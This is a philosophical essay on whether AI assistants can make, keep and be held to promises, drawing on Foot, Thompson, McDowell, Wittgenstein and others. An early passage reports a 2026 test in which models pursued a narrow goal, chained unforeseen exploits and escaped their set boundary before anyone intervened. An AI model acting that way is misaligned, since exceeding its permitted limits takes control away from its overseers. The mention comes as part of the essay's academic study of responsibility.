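*Asymmetric Communication* argues that the three conditions hold however capable a model becomes. A commitment puts its holder in a position where others can challenge and penalise them. This position is not an ability, so even impressive behaviour could not prove that a model has it. The paper therefore treats agents as a form of delegated human action. It discusses a July 2026 incident in which models pursuing a narrow goal in a test combined several unforeseen exploits and got past the boundary set for them before anyone intervened.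 People had chosen the goal, the permissions and the boundary, and people, not the models, were responsible for the breach.

This is often persuasive when applied to the rent. Suppose the tenant's agent and the landlord's agent agree by email to move the due date to Monday, and nobody reads the exchange. Whether the landlord is bound surely depends on what the landlord authorised, not on anything about the two agents.

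The claim that only people do the assessing is harder to accept. An agent that tells a user "your lease says the first, not the fifth" is challenging a claim and giving evidence, and a sensible user accepts the correction. A friend's correction also achieves nothing if everybody ignores it, so needing the user to grant it standing doesn't set the agent's correction apart. If the difference is that people give each other a standing they don't give agents, then it lies in how people behave, not in what a model must always be. *Asymmetric Communication* allows that future institutions might change who can have this standing, and rules out only that a model could gain it through its own abilities. Companies are a partial precedent, since the law makes them capable of owing money and breaking contracts, although people have to act for them.

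The paper establishes that improving a model will not by itself make it answerable for its promises. Somebody would have to treat it as answerable, and at present a user who misses the rent deadline can complain only to the company.

### Trust and friction

Beran (2026), in *Alone Together*, also finds the gap in people's relations with the model, but he starts from conversation. He asked ChatGPT to recommend songs with what he calls "melancholic euphoria", and gave a song by the band Stereolab as an example. ChatGPT replied with words like "dreamy" and "ethereal" and suggested songs that seemed to him to miss the point. When a friend misses the point just as badly, Beran laughs, the friend defends the choice or tries another song, and sometimes they discover something they both love. With ChatGPT, he dismisses the suggestion and soon gives up.

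A friend might also press Beran to say what he means, tease him for rambling, or admit to having once had the same feeling and lost it. ChatGPT can write such sentences when asked, but Beran does not feel pressed by them. He compares himself to a diarist Wittgenstein imagines, who writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation occurs. Nobody else can check the entries, so there is no difference between an entry seeming right to the diarist and being right.

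Beran thinks his exchanges with ChatGPT lack trust. He means something that runs through all the ways people treat one another and lets them keep talking when they don't yet know quite what they mean, rather than a feeling. Since he and ChatGPT never had such trust, its failures don't breach it. He says people lack the concepts and imagination to relate to chatbots in this way, but trust between people and chatbots might still develop. He does not conclude that chatbots are incapable of conversation.

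Beran admits that his evidence comes from his own conversations, which were on a subject that almost nobody could define. By contrast, anybody with access to the phone can check whether a reminder came on Friday. There is also friction when an agent refuses to mark the rent as paid because the bank account shows otherwise. Beran's point about breach applies better to reminders, since a user whose reminder never came might be furious, but probably in the way one is furious with a faulty boiler.

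People's attitudes to AI could change. Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature Machine*, quotes Martin Stokhof's prediction that people who grow up with AI in much the same ways as they grow up with other people will have the same attitudes to both. Mollema notes that some users have already fallen in love with chatbots, but he thinks it a mistake to credit these systems with emotions, because they lack a body that maintains itself. Trust can also be misplaced in a simpler way, since believing an empty promise doesn't make the system any more able to keep it. So people's attitudes matter for whether an agent can be held to its word, but the agent must also be able to keep it.

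### The robots nobody noticed

Sunday Grève agrees with the critics Dreyfus and Fuchs that a mind of the human sort requires sharing the human form of life. He denies that this excludes machines, because he thinks a form of life is only a pattern of activity. We find the pattern by looking at living things and abstracting from them, much as we can describe a waltz without describing any particular couple, but nothing in the pattern restricts it to living things. Wittgenstein remarks that we call something conscious, or blind, only if it is a living human being or behaves like one, and a thing could behave like a living human being without being alive. A few minutes of such behaviour would not be enough for having a mind, since a skilled puppeteer could make a puppet behave that way. The behaviour has to fit into the whole pattern, including what comes before and after it.

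To show that a machine could fit the pattern, Sunday Grève imagines a history in which humans and humanoid robots have always lived together in roughly equal numbers, and for thousands of years nobody has noticed the difference. The robots digest food and have children, and perhaps only their nervous systems are unlike ours. Then somebody discovers that half the population is made of silicon. He says the carbon half would have no good reason to conclude that the others never thought or felt anything. In that society, words like "human", "intelligent" and "alive" developed to describe what both groups have in common.

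A natural objection is that the humans have been fooled for so long that the mistake has become part of their language, while we can see from outside that the robots are only very advanced automata. Sunday Grève finds this response in the philosopher John Searle, who thought that we credit animals with minds partly because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. Searle said that if we opened a robot's head and found no brain, we would rightly conclude that it was an ingenious dummy.

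Sunday Grève replies that our words have the same history as theirs. People learned to talk about pain, hope and thought when they knew next to nothing about brains. They applied these words to one another because of how they acted, never because of what was in their heads. He asks us to imagine that a close friend's head opens over dinner and reveals wires, while the friend calmly explains the situation. He doubts that we would decide the friend had never been conscious.

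This reply is rather quick, because people also talked about gold for centuries before they knew any chemistry, yet fool's gold was never gold. The word referred to whatever the genuine samples had in common. In the imagined history, the samples for "pain" included robots from the start, but in our history everyone we applied the word to had a brain. Sunday Grève answers that a word can still apply to new cases unlike the old ones. That is true of some words, but he needs it to be true of "pain", and if "pain" works like "gold", Searle could be right about us even if he is wrong about the imagined society. "Promise" is much less like "gold", because it names something that people do with one another, and nobody ever tested whether a promise was genuine by finding out what the speaker was made of. The argument therefore supports the claim that machines could take part in practices better than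 the claim that they could feel pain.

Sunday Grève sets an extremely high standard for the robots because he wants to show that a machine could have a mind exactly like ours. They must sweat, breathe, get drunk, sleep, grow, go through puberty and decay. They must also have human limits on memory and speed of thought, so a superhuman robot would fail. He finds it hard to believe that anyone would want to build a machine that meets this standard.

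An assistant that only exchanges text falls far short of this standard. His conclusion applies when nobody can tell humans and robots apart without opening their heads. People can tell an assistant from a human without doing that, because it had no childhood, doesn't get sleepy, and can hold thousands of conversations at once. The imagined history therefore doesn't support the idea that today's models share the human form of life as a whole.

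Sunday Grève's account seems to rule out language models sharing even part of the human form of life, such as promising, because he thinks that each part of a form of life gets its nature from the whole. On his view, a dog's fear is a different thing that resembles human fear, rather than human fear with something missing. He holds that no other known animal shares any part of the human form of life, not even eating or walking. An assistant's promises would then, at best, resemble human promises. He makes a similar point about arithmetic, agreeing with Fuchs that most computers do not compute in the sense in which schoolchildren do with pen and paper.

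This idea is hard to apply consistently. If the whole determines every part, a promise made in a village without clocks or written contracts is not the same thing as a promise made in a modern city, and a historian who calls both promises is mistaken. If both are promises, only some differences in the surroundings matter, and we have to ask which ones matter for the practice in question. Sunday Grève himself applies "form of life" to small patterns as well as large ones, and he treats Wittgenstein's list of language-games as a list of forms of life. Promising a reminder for Friday has a lot to do with being there on Friday and answering for a failure, and little to do with sweat or puberty. An agent can be there on Friday and can, to some extent, answer for a failure.

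### Acting within a form of life without being a member

An agent that takes part in many human practices but lacks much of human life might be said to act within our form of life without being a member of it. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, defends a view of this kind against the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi. Fazi thinks that language models produce real language because they combine a mass of fragments into a coherent whole, somewhat as Immanuel Kant thought the mind does. But a model cannot sense anything outside itself. It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with memories of childhood summers on the coast. Fazi concludes that the model puts together a world of its own, separate from the one people live in.

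Denson agrees about the language but rejects the separate world. He draws on Donald Davidson, who denied that we can make sense of a language whose speakers conceive of everything in a way we cannot understand. To recognise something as a language, we must be able to translate a good deal of it, and we can do that only if its sentences are mostly about things we talk about too. Even mistakes depend on this shared subject matter. If an assistant says the rent was due last week, the user can call this false only because they are both talking about the same rent.

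Denson argues that the people who wrote the training text connect the model's sentences to the world. These people lived among the things they described. Their beliefs together shape what the model produces, though it does not preserve them individually, and in this way people serve as the model's senses. Its sentences are therefore rooted in a form of life comparable to ours, and they have effects in the only world there is. Denson still maintains that people and machines are "not on equal footing". He suggests that Martin Heidegger's phrase "poor in world", which Heidegger applied to animals, might suit machines better.

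Denson's view explains the reminder better than Fazi's does. If the assistant's "Friday" belonged to a world inside the model, nothing that happened on the user's Friday could break the promise. But his argument is about sentences, so it applies equally to a printed train timetable, which is in real language, is about real Fridays, draws on what people know, and is sometimes wrong. Nobody thinks a timetable takes part in human practices. An agent differs because it can answer a question, accept or dispute a correction, and act on what it has said. Denson's middle position needs something like the four checks to explain why an agent is more than a text.

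With that addition, the middle position describes an agent of 2026 well and lets us ask what membership would add. People both make and receive promises. Someone who tells a friend "I promise to let you know how it goes with the landlord", and then forgets, owes the friend an apology. Most people who broke the same promise to an agent would not think they owed it an apology, and it is hard to say what the agent would be forgiving. So the agent can make promises in a limited way, but people do not yet think it can receive them. Penco reports that Neumayer suggested in 1986 that people might bring robots into their form of life simply by dealing with them. One sign of this would be that users kept their promises to an agent because they thought they owed it to the agent.

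## Whether standards tied to a species can apply to a model

An agent could take part in promising and still have no reason to keep its promises. Philippa Foot once thought this could be true of people. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued instead that a person who sees no reason to keep a promise reasons badly, and that this is a defect in the same general sense as weak roots in a tree. If she is right, the standard for reasoning well depends on the reasoner's species. A language model belongs to no species, so it is unclear what standard could apply to it.

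### What lionesses and landlords need

Foot begins with a point about the word "good" that she took from the philosopher Peter Geach (Deligiorgi 2019, *Moral Natural Norms*). "This is a red shoe" divides into "this is red" and "this is a shoe", but "this is a good horse" does not divide in the same way. To call something good, we need to know what kind of thing it is.

For a living thing, the standard comes from natural-historical judgements such as "wolves hunt in packs". Foot uses only those that matter to how the species lives. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, her interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she says that a peacock needs the colours in its tail to find a mate, so a dull tail is a defect. As far as she knows, the small blue patch on a blue tit does nothing for the bird, so a blue tit without one is only odd. She also considers only the species' usual surroundings, so gentleness is a defect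 in a predator even though it might suit one in a zoo.

Foot calls what a species needs in this way an "Aristotelian necessity". In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she defines it as something that is necessary "because and in so far as good hangs on it". Plants must have water, and lionesses must teach their cubs to kill. "Must" here means that they cannot do well otherwise. It does not express a law of nature, since plants often go without water. Human beings need a memory good enough for learning a language, but they do not need to dive like gannets. The idea goes back to Foot's friend Elizabeth Anscombe. Vogler's *Aristotelian Necessity* (2020) credits Foot with the name, though Foot herself credits Anscombe.

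*Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* (McCarthy, 2002) treats promising as Foot's central human example, which also comes from Anscombe. Human life depends on people getting each other to do things without force. For example, a landlord cannot stand over a tenant all month, so he hands over the keys in return for a promise to pay.

Promises have long puzzled philosophers because people seem to create an obligation simply by announcing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises likens this to an incantation. Foot makes it less mysterious by describing promises as a tool that people invented to live better. The tool works only if people treat having promised something as a reason to do it.

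Foot's best-known example is an explorer and anthropologist who promised a Malay servant never to photograph him. As Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"* recounts, the explorer later had the chance to take a valuable picture and get away with it, but he had given his word. Foot comments that the obligation is not absolute, but that it still holds when breaking the promise would do no harm.

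No human need seems to depend on one secret photograph, so it is fair to ask why the explorer should not take it. The answer has to be that people need others who treat a promise itself as the reason to keep it. If the explorer kept his promises only when breaking them would hurt somebody, the servant could rely on the explorer's estimate of the harm but not on his word. Someone who treats the promise as the reason would not take the photograph even if nobody would ever find out.

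Foot says that animals go for the good thing they see, whereas human beings go for what they *see as* good and can ask why they should. Responding to reasons is therefore something a human being can do well or badly. Foot tells Voorhoeve that virtues are dispositions to take certain things as reasons for action, and that vices are defects of the will. Someone who ignores promises lacks something human beings need, namely the recognition of a reason. Voorhoeve asks about a "cool calculating man" who cares nothing for morality. Foot concedes that "irrational" may not be quite the word for him, but insists that he is defective because he fails to act on something that is a reason.

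Foot argues against the view that reasons depend on what the agent cares about. She asks Voorhoeve about a young smoker who cares how well dressed he will be at 40 but not how healthy. Voorhoeve is reluctant to call the smoker's attitude perfectly rational. Foot replies that it will be very hard to find a basis for practical reason that includes prudence but leaves out justice, since human beings need both. A strict follower of Hume can reject this argument by saying that the smoker makes no mistake, but few people would find it easy to tell the smoker that.

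Her other argument comes from Warren Quinn. *Rationality and Goodness* (Foot, 2004) quotes a letter of February 1944 in which a farm boy from the Sudetenland tells his parents that he must die because he refused to join the SS. Joining would have saved his life, and he presumably wanted to live. A theory that bases reasons on present desires or on long-term self-interest cannot show that he chose rationally. Quinn asked why anyone should think practical rationality so important if it could permit or even demand disgraceful acts. Foot concludes that such theories are at fault, not the farm boy. She does not claim that moral reasons always outweigh others. A friend who spends Friday at a hospital bedside may reasonably skip the rent reminder.

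Only readers who are already sure that the farm boy chose well will find Quinn's question persuasive. Levy (2009) argues more generally that natural goodness may be a real kind of goodness but is not an adequate foundation for practical rationality or the traditional virtues.

### Thompson's three degrees

In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson thinks that Foot's critics usually treat three separate claims as one, and that her writing partly encourages this. Each claim in the table depends on the one above it, so a reader can accept the upper ones without the lower ones.

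| Degree | What it adds | Who could stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Practical reason can belong to a life-form, as sight does, and what counts as reasoning well may differ between life-forms | Someone who thinks human beings reason only about how to get what they want |
| Local | Human beings also act on reasons of other kinds | An immoralist such as Callicles in Plato's *Gorgias*, who denies that justice is one of them |
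| Substantive | Those reasons include justice, benevolence and prudence | Foot |

At the logical degree, Thompson compares practical reason to eyesight. Failing to tell two colours apart is a defect in some species but not in others. Likewise, there could be a species whose members reason only about means and take all their ends from appetite. He calls this a Humean form of rational life. A member of that species who was not moved by a promise would not be defective. The logical degree therefore conflicts both with Humeans who think all practical reason must be like this and with Kantians who think none could be.

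Thompson also denies that practical reason is a historical invention like money and banking. He thinks the human power to reason about what to do evolved, as did the power to speak, although particular languages such as Finnish and Old Irish are products of history. He allows that people may be able to exercise their power to reason only through practices they have learned. A language model has learned from the products of those practices, but without the natural capacity that, on his view, the practices develop in human beings.

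The evidence for the local degree is that people ordinarily tell one another that a plan is unfair or foolish without first studying what the other person wants. Thompson sees no reason to assume that such judgements are all false of our species if they could be true of some possible one.

Thompson does not think that the substantive degree can be proved from outside. Close observation of human beings would not reveal that justice gives them reasons. They know this from inside, and it is true partly because they generally think this way. Thompson compares this to what Kant called the "fact of reason", and he accepts that members of a more selfish species, if such a species is possible, would be in the same position with their own standards. Foot therefore does not have to supply a proof that she could not give. But it also means that human confidence in promises is about human beings and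 is not evidence about an assistant.

### Evolution and the authority of reason

Evolution can favour vicious traits. Suppose that some of our ancestors left more descendants by cheating strangers. If pack hunting sets a standard for wolves because it helps them survive and breed, cheating would seem to set one for us. Crane and Sandler's *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness* (2017) discusses two critics of Foot, William FitzPatrick and Joseph Millum, who argue that biological functions depend on evolutionary history. Millum adds that perfect virtue does not generally increase human beings' evolutionary fitness.

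Foot replies that survival and reproduction are not the measure of the human good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) cites her view that an inability to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be defective. Justice may even require people to give up their lives. On this reading, human nature sets standards for how people reason, and governs their actions only through that reasoning.

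This answers the objection, but it limits what the wolf example can show. If we measure the good of wolves and the good of people by different things, then judgements about wolves and about promise-keepers share only a pattern, in which we compare an individual with its kind. The wolf example helps to show that a judgement with this pattern can state a fact, but it isn't evidence that promises bind anyone.

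Deligiorgi develops a Kantian objection partly from McDowell's story of a wolf that acquires reason and asks why it should do its share of the hunting. She grants that people can learn from natural history what is good for them, but denies that it can give a moral "ought" its authority. On her reading, Foot's norms are still means to a good, so they carry an unstated condition, as in "keep your promises *if* human life is to go well." Kant held that a moral law binds every rational being, and no fact about one species could make it do so.

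The explorer's case partly answers this objection. He has a reason to keep his promise even though keeping it does no good on that occasion, so the promise is more than a means to him. The objection applies better to the practice of promising as a whole, which Foot does justify by what human beings need. Her supporters can add that once it is shown to be rational to keep the promise, no further reason can be given, so it is a mistake to demand some further authority.

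Deligiorgi describes Kant's fact of reason as primitive, and says that Kant supplies nothing more basic to support it. Kant and Thompson therefore both rely on a certainty that they cannot derive from anything else, but Kant's covers all rational beings and Thompson's covers only beings of a certain kind. Human examples cannot settle which of them is right, because every human reasoner is both rational and human.

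### A reasoner with no life-form

Under Thompson's modest definition, a practical reasoner does something on the basis of a thought about doing it. An AI assistant that cancels a rent reminder because the rent has already been paid at least seems to meet this definition. If it does reason practically, by what standard does it reason well or badly?

Perhaps no standard applies to the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a fern's growth can go wrong but a rubbish heap's cannot, because only the fern has a life-form to set a standard. If the assistant is like the heap, a missed reminder is only bad luck for the user. That seems too strong, because an assistant that sets out to warn the user before the rent is due and schedules the message for the day after has made a mistake, whatever sort of thing it is. Thompson holds that reasoning about means is part of the idea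 of practical reason, so any practical reasoner should at least be able to do that badly. A weaker claim is that a reasoner without a life-form can be faulted *only* for its choice of means. The assistant could then get out of its promise by giving up the aim of sending the reminder, and nobody could fault its reasoning.

We might instead judge the assistant as an artefact, by its function. Foot calls this secondary goodness because it depends on what people want from the thing, as the goodness of a house does. On this view, a missed reminder is a fault in a product. Saying "I promise" adds very little unless it leads the user to expect more, because an assistant that had replied "OK" would have had the same job to do on Friday.

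Judging the assistant by the practices in which it works fits the user's complaint on Saturday better. A chess program that moves a bishop like a rook has made an illegal move, even though it has no life-form. Similarly, if the assistant really takes part in promising, it has broken its word. But the rules of chess don't give the program any reason to play legally. On Foot's late view, promises give people reasons because human good depends on them, and only the user's good depends on the reminder.

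The assistant gets nothing from keeping its word, but this need not matter, since the explorer got nothing from keeping his. The explorer, however, belonged to a species that depends on such promises, and the assistant could do without them. Foot's argument shows that human beings need others to keep promises, but not that anything able to meet this need has a reason to do so. The practice verdict requires a further argument for that second claim.

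Or the human standard might apply to the assistant because it uses human concepts. It learned the word "promise" from people who treat promises as reasons to act. Someone who says "I promised, but that has no bearing on what I should do" seems not to have understood the word. On this view, an assistant that drops the reminder for no reason violates a standard it acquired in learning the word.

But people can use such words without accepting the standards they express. A historian can explain which acts would have dishonoured a medieval knight without feeling bound by the code, and the assistant may use "promise" in the same way. Human writing also includes the speeches of Callicles and the arguments of Hobbes, so a model that takes over our concepts also takes over the case against justice. Some of what it borrows would also fit it badly. For example, a young smoker should think about his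 lungs at 40, but the assistant has no obvious equivalent.

Of these verdicts, the borrowed standard would give the promise the most weight for the assistant itself, but it depends on how the model uses the concept, and the model's fluency is not enough to establish that. The artefact verdict assumes the least about what happens inside the model. Most people would also choose it first, so it matters how much it excludes.

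### Judging an assistant as a member of its kind

Crane and Sandler argue that Foot was right about the pattern of judgement but wrong to think that it belongs only to living things. They call the general pattern kind evaluation:

- A thing belongs to a certain kind.
- Members of that kind are supposed to have a certain feature.
- This thing has the feature, or lacks it.
- In that respect, it is a good member of its kind or a deficient one.

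A thing can fail to meet the standard for its kind and still belong to that kind. A stopped clock is still a clock, and a rabbit that refuses grass is still a rabbit. Otherwise, nothing could be a *bad* clock. Some kinds have no such standard. For example, it is doubtful whether a stone the size of a golf ball counts as a pebble, but its size doesn't make it a defective one.

The source of the "supposed to" differs in each case. For clocks, it is what makers and users intend and expect. For rabbits, it is how they stay alive and breed when they succeed. Crane and Sandler think moral evaluation has its own source. They apply it to people as moral agents, not as human beings. A baby is fully human, but nobody calls it wicked, because it cannot yet think about what it ought to do. Moral agents are supposed to use their practical reason well, in pursuit of a good human life and other ends they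 can justify.

If this is right, the artefact verdict can be true without excluding the others, because one thing can belong to several kinds. Developers built the assistant for a purpose, but its function need not be the only standard for judging it. Crane and Sandler say that we judge guide dogs much as we judge artefacts, by what we want from them, and a healthy dog may be a hopeless guide. They also say in a note that artificially intelligent moral agents are possible. An assistant that could understand moral concepts, form principles with them and apply them in deciding what to do might be both an excellent product and a bad moral agent.

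Crane and Sandler's account covers more reasoners than Foot's but provides less guidance about them, because "use practical reason well" is not very informative until we know what counts as doing so. For human beings, they answer this by appealing to human needs. People should be trustworthy, for example, because they depend on relationships that require trust. Crane and Sandler would need a different argument to show that an agent without such needs should be trustworthy. They suggest that consistency may require those who care about their own flourishing to care about other people's too. But this argument applies only to beings with some flourishing of their own to care about, and it is doubtful that the assistant has any.

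Judging an assistant as an artefact also leaves open who decides what it is supposed to do. Crane and Sandler set two conditions for belonging to an artefact kind. First, someone must design the thing for a job, expect it to do that job or intend to use it for that job. Second, the thing must come close enough to being able to do the job for that design, expectation or intention to be reasonable. A plastic grocery bag can become an ice pack, and a bad one if it leaks, but a car cannot become even a bad earplug because it is nowhere near able to do an earplug's job.

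By these conditions, a chat assistant without a scheduler isn't a reminder service at all, so it can't be a poor one. The mistake on Monday was the promise, which misled the user about what kind of thing the assistant was. An agent that has a working scheduler and fails to use it is a poor reminder service.

Either the company or the user can meet the condition about intentions and expectations, and they may want different things. In an early essay that Deligiorgi discusses, Foot observed that words like "farmer" and "daughter" imply standards that depend on what we expect of such people. "Assistant" is also such a word, and it described a human role long before it described software. By choosing it, developers encouraged users to expect what they would expect of a person in the job, including that an assistant keeps its promises to the person it helps.

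A company could still start treating an assistant as a product for keeping people in conversation. By that standard, a missed reminder might do no harm, and might even count as a success if the user came back to complain. Users could object that this is not what an assistant is, but their objection would rest on expectations that the company can gradually change.

Nobody could have changed the explorer's standard in this way. A museum that wanted the photograph might have thought him a poor collector, but only the servant could have released him from his promise. If the assistant is only an artefact, the company can end the assistant's obligation to send the reminder on Friday by rewriting the specification. If the assistant is a party to the promise, rewriting the specification only makes it more likely to break its word, and the obligation lasts until it sends the reminder or the user releases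 it.

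## Whether training can give a model a second nature

Foot and Thompson base the standards of practical reason on the kind of living thing a reasoner is. *Phronesis as Ethical Expertise* calls this a naturalism of first nature and contrasts it with the naturalism of second nature that Julia Annas and John McDowell defend. McDowell's version looks more promising for a language model, which had no birth or childhood but has had extensive training.

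### McDowell's problem and his answer

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell asks how our thoughts can be right or wrong about the world. A tenant who sees in the lease that the rent is due on Friday has a reason to believe it. If a knock on the head caused the same belief, the knock might excuse the tenant for holding it but would not be a reason for it. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used the term "space of reasons" for the setting in which people justify what they say.

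Seeing a page is also a natural event, in which light reaches an eye and nerves fire. Wright explains in *Human Nature?* that modern naturalism treats nature as a "realm of law" that science could describe completely without mentioning meaning or purpose. If nature is only that, an event in the eye can cause a belief, but it is hard to see how it could justify one. Likewise, a promise made on Monday might cause a person's movements on Friday, but nothing in the scientific description would make it a reason for them.

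One response is to deny that talk of reasons describes anything real. Another, which McDowell calls bald naturalism, tries to find reasons in the scientific description. Wright doubts this can work. A neuroscientist might identify someone's beliefs and desires with brain states and show that these states move the person's arm, and still not explain why the beliefs and desires make it sensible to move the arm. A third response, "rampant platonism", places reasons outside nature, which makes it seem a lucky accident that any animal can recognise them.

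McDowell rejects the assumption behind all three, that only what science can bring under laws is natural. Children come to respond to reasons by learning a language and growing up among people who already do so. This gives them a second nature. In his replies to critics in *Reason and Nature*, McDowell (2000) compares the change to puberty. Both are part of how human beings normally mature, so neither is supernatural.

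Some of those critics, at the University of Münster, asked how, if natural science can completely describe an infant's abilities, those abilities turn into ones it can't. Pointing to upbringing doesn't explain this. McDowell declined to give a detailed account and said he needed only the contrast with the supernatural. His answer removes one reason to think that responsiveness to reasons has no place in nature. But it doesn't explain what produces that responsiveness, so we can't use it to determine whether training a neural network would.

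In another reply, McDowell points out that an event falls under a law only under some description, and that another description may make sense of the same event as a response to a reason. So the fact that everything in a model is arithmetic does not show that the model cannot respond to reasons, although people often argue that it does. McDowell admits that his reply may not satisfy everyone. If every action also has a description under which it follows from natural laws, we can still ask how free it is, and that doubt applies to people as well as models.

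A creature can have a second nature without responding to reasons. McDowell says that rolling over on command can be second nature to a dog, and that we understand this behaviour much as we understand a dog chasing a squirrel. Vices are second nature too, as with a coward who has learned to see danger as a reason to run when it isn't one. Almost any post-trained model has a second nature in the sense that a dog can, since training has given it lasting habits. It is much harder to tell whether those habits involve responding to reasons, and whether the reasons are good ones.

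### The rational wolf

Whyman's *Dialectical Aristotelianism* retells a parable from McDowell's essay "Two Sorts of Naturalism" in which a pack of wolves suddenly acquires reason. Hunting together still comes naturally to them, and they still need meat. But each wolf can now step back from an impulse and ask, "Why should I do this?" It can even consider becoming a vegetarian. McDowell thinks we could not make sense of the wolves as rational without this freedom.

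Suppose a wolf wonders whether to hang back during the hunt and take its share of the meat afterwards. Another wolf tells it that wolves hunt in packs. This is true, but it doesn't help a wolf that is asking why it should do what wolves do. A better answer is that wolves get what they need most reliably by hunting together, which McDowell accepts as a reason. But a reason that holds for wolves in general may not settle what this wolf should do tonight, because the others might catch the deer without it.

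The parable challenges Foot's argument that human beings need promises and that someone who sees no reason to keep them is therefore defective. A rational person could accept her whole account of human needs and still ask, "Why should *I* keep this one?" Schuringa, in *Nature, spirit and second nature*, reads the parable as a reason for Foot to make clear that she is not trying to base ethics on non-ethical facts about human beings. She can largely agree, since she holds that human nature governs what people do only through their reasoning. But she can no longer hope, if she ever did, that natural history could persuade someone who did not already see promises as reasons.

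McDowell thinks people who ask the wolf's question have to answer it from within the outlook their upbringing gave them. A well-brought-up person sees that the servant trusted the explorer's word, and that this is a reason not to take the photograph. Once people can use reason to question the impulses of first nature, virtue takes on the authority those impulses used to have.

In this account, first nature still supplies the abilities that upbringing develops and the needs that people reflect on. McDowell says it also limits which conclusions reflection can intelligibly reach. We can understand a wolf that considers giving up meat, but a wolf that thought it made no difference whether the pack starved would hardly seem to be thinking about how to live. Similarly, people would have little use for promises if they never forgot anything and never depended on one another.

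### Is second nature something added?

Thompson thinks this gives human nature too small a role, an objection Whyman sets out from Thompson's lecture "Forms of Nature". If reason frees the wolf from the standards of wolves and people from the standards of people, then rational wolves, people and Martians all face the same requirements. We would have explained what it is to be rational, but not what it is to be a rational *human being*. Aristotle observed that "straight" means the same everywhere, while what is healthy for a man may not be healthy for a fish, and Thompson takes practical wisdom to be like health. On this view, human beings don't need a second nature to put them in touch with the requirements of reason, because those requirements already belong to their first nature.

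As Thompson recognises, this seems to invite a silly kind of conservatism: "Human beings dance, so I'll dance too." His answer, as with justice, is that we know human life from the inside, so we don't have to observe it and copy the results. Whyman illustrates this with football. A journalist can learn all the rules and tactics, but only a player knows when to shoot, and that knowledge exists only because people play. Human beings also question customs as well as follow them. This answers the charge of blind imitation, but it is less clear what would make one criticism of human life better than another if the standard is itself human.

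McDowell's view is also less detached from human life than Thompson suggests. In his replies to critics, he denies that the space of reasons has a layout independent of anything human. He links facts with what can be thought, and when asked whose thinking he means, he answers "ours". That includes oneself and the people one can talk to, and then anyone else who is mutually intelligible with them, with no sharp boundary. Martians would count if we and they could understand one another.

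Both philosophers are harder to understand if we picture second nature as an extra layer. On that picture, the rational wolf looks like an ordinary wolf with a new faculty that supervises its impulses. Schuringa calls the rational wolf *Canis lupus sapiens* and asks whether it would share a first nature with the grey wolf. He thinks it is a mistake to read McDowell as saying that it would. That reading keeps the narrow scientific idea of nature and adds something to it, whereas McDowell wants to show that the idea was too narrow from the start.

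*Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks* (Schuringa 2022) likewise warns against thinking that upbringing gives a mere animal something it lacked. McDowell once wrote that human beings are born mere animals and are transformed into thinkers, but he later took this back. If upbringing instead develops a potential that human beings already have, acquiring a second nature is part of living a human life, much as learning to fly is part of a swallow's. This view brings McDowell closer to Thompson, although they still disagree about whether practical wisdom differs between kinds of rational being.

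Schuringa quotes Thompson's complaint that McDowell's second natures are really cultures that individuals take on. He does not say whether Thompson's critique succeeds, but he uses it to separate two things that McDowell conflates: practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters in a situation, and an ethical outlook, which belongs to a time and place. His example is Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, whose thinking he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear's imagined account. Crow warriors had shown courage by claiming enemy territory and being ready to die rather than give it up. When white settlement ended that kind of warfare, nothing a warrior did could count as courage in the old sense. Plenty Coups came to see courage in listening to hard messages, and he recommended that his people centre their lives on education. On Schuringa's reading, his outlook changed almost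 completely, but the wisdom that guided him through the change stayed the same.

### A second nature with no first nature under it

On Thompson's view, training can do very little to give a language model a second nature, because the model lacks the natural capacity that an upbringing develops. The model might learn a vast amount about human wisdom, but only in the way the journalist knows football, and better training would only improve that kind of knowledge.

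McDowell's view more readily allows a model to have a second nature of the human sort, because he does not tie good reasons to a species. A model that has learned a human language is already easier for us to talk to than most imaginable Martians. But McDowell is describing a circle of thinkers, and being able to follow what a model writes does not prove that the model is a thinker. His view gives no reason to think that a model does have such a second nature.

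It is not obvious what a model's first nature would be. One candidate is the untrained network, whose connections are set more or less at random. It has some capacity to learn, which is part of what first nature gives a child, but it has no needs and no way of living. The other candidate is the base model, but it acquired its habits from text written by adults who had already had an upbringing, so it already has culture without an animal nature beneath it.

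Human habits fit human needs, which a model that learns the habits may not share. Composers write places to breathe into a song, and an organist who plays the tune may keep the pauses, though an organ does not need them. An assistant that writes "I won't forget" may be keeping a human habit in the same way. The assurance can still be right for the user, who does forget things, just as the pause can still be right for the music. But the assistant's own life does not explain why it gives the assurance.

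Schuringa's remarks on the grammar of "second nature" raise a further difficulty. We ordinarily say that something becomes second nature *to someone*, as keeping promises might be second nature to Anna. With an assistant, it is again unclear whether that "someone" is the network or the persona. If users can easily get the same network to play a character who breaks promises, then keeping them is second nature to the persona at most.

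A model could thus have a second nature in a thin sense without a first nature. Whether it could have the fuller kind, which includes responsiveness to reasons, depends on where the reasons come from. If a promise gives the speaker a reason to keep it because the speaker belongs to a species that needs promises, training cannot give a model that reason. But if the reason comes from the user's reliance on the promise, a model's lack of needs does not prevent it from responding.

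### How training differs from an upbringing

Long before a child can make a promise, it cries, gets hungry, reaches for people and looks where its mother looks. Adults who teach it to keep its word are teaching a child who already cares whether they come back. Pretraining starts with none of this. Post-training, by contrast, starts with a base model that can already continue a sermon on keeping promises or a swindler's pitch, so developers are choosing among ways of talking about promises more than they are introducing the idea.

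In pretraining, nobody corrects the model in the ordinary sense. The text's author takes no part, and an algorithm adjusts the model to predict whatever the author wrote, whether that was "I promised, so I must" or "I promised, so what?" Post-training is more like correction, because people or other models judge the model's answers, but the correction runs mostly one way. A child soon learns to say "But you promised!" to its parents, and a decent parent will sometimes admit fault. Holding adults to their word may teach a child as much about promises as being held to its own. A model can object to a bad instruction in training, but the people who design the training decide whether the objection earns a reward.

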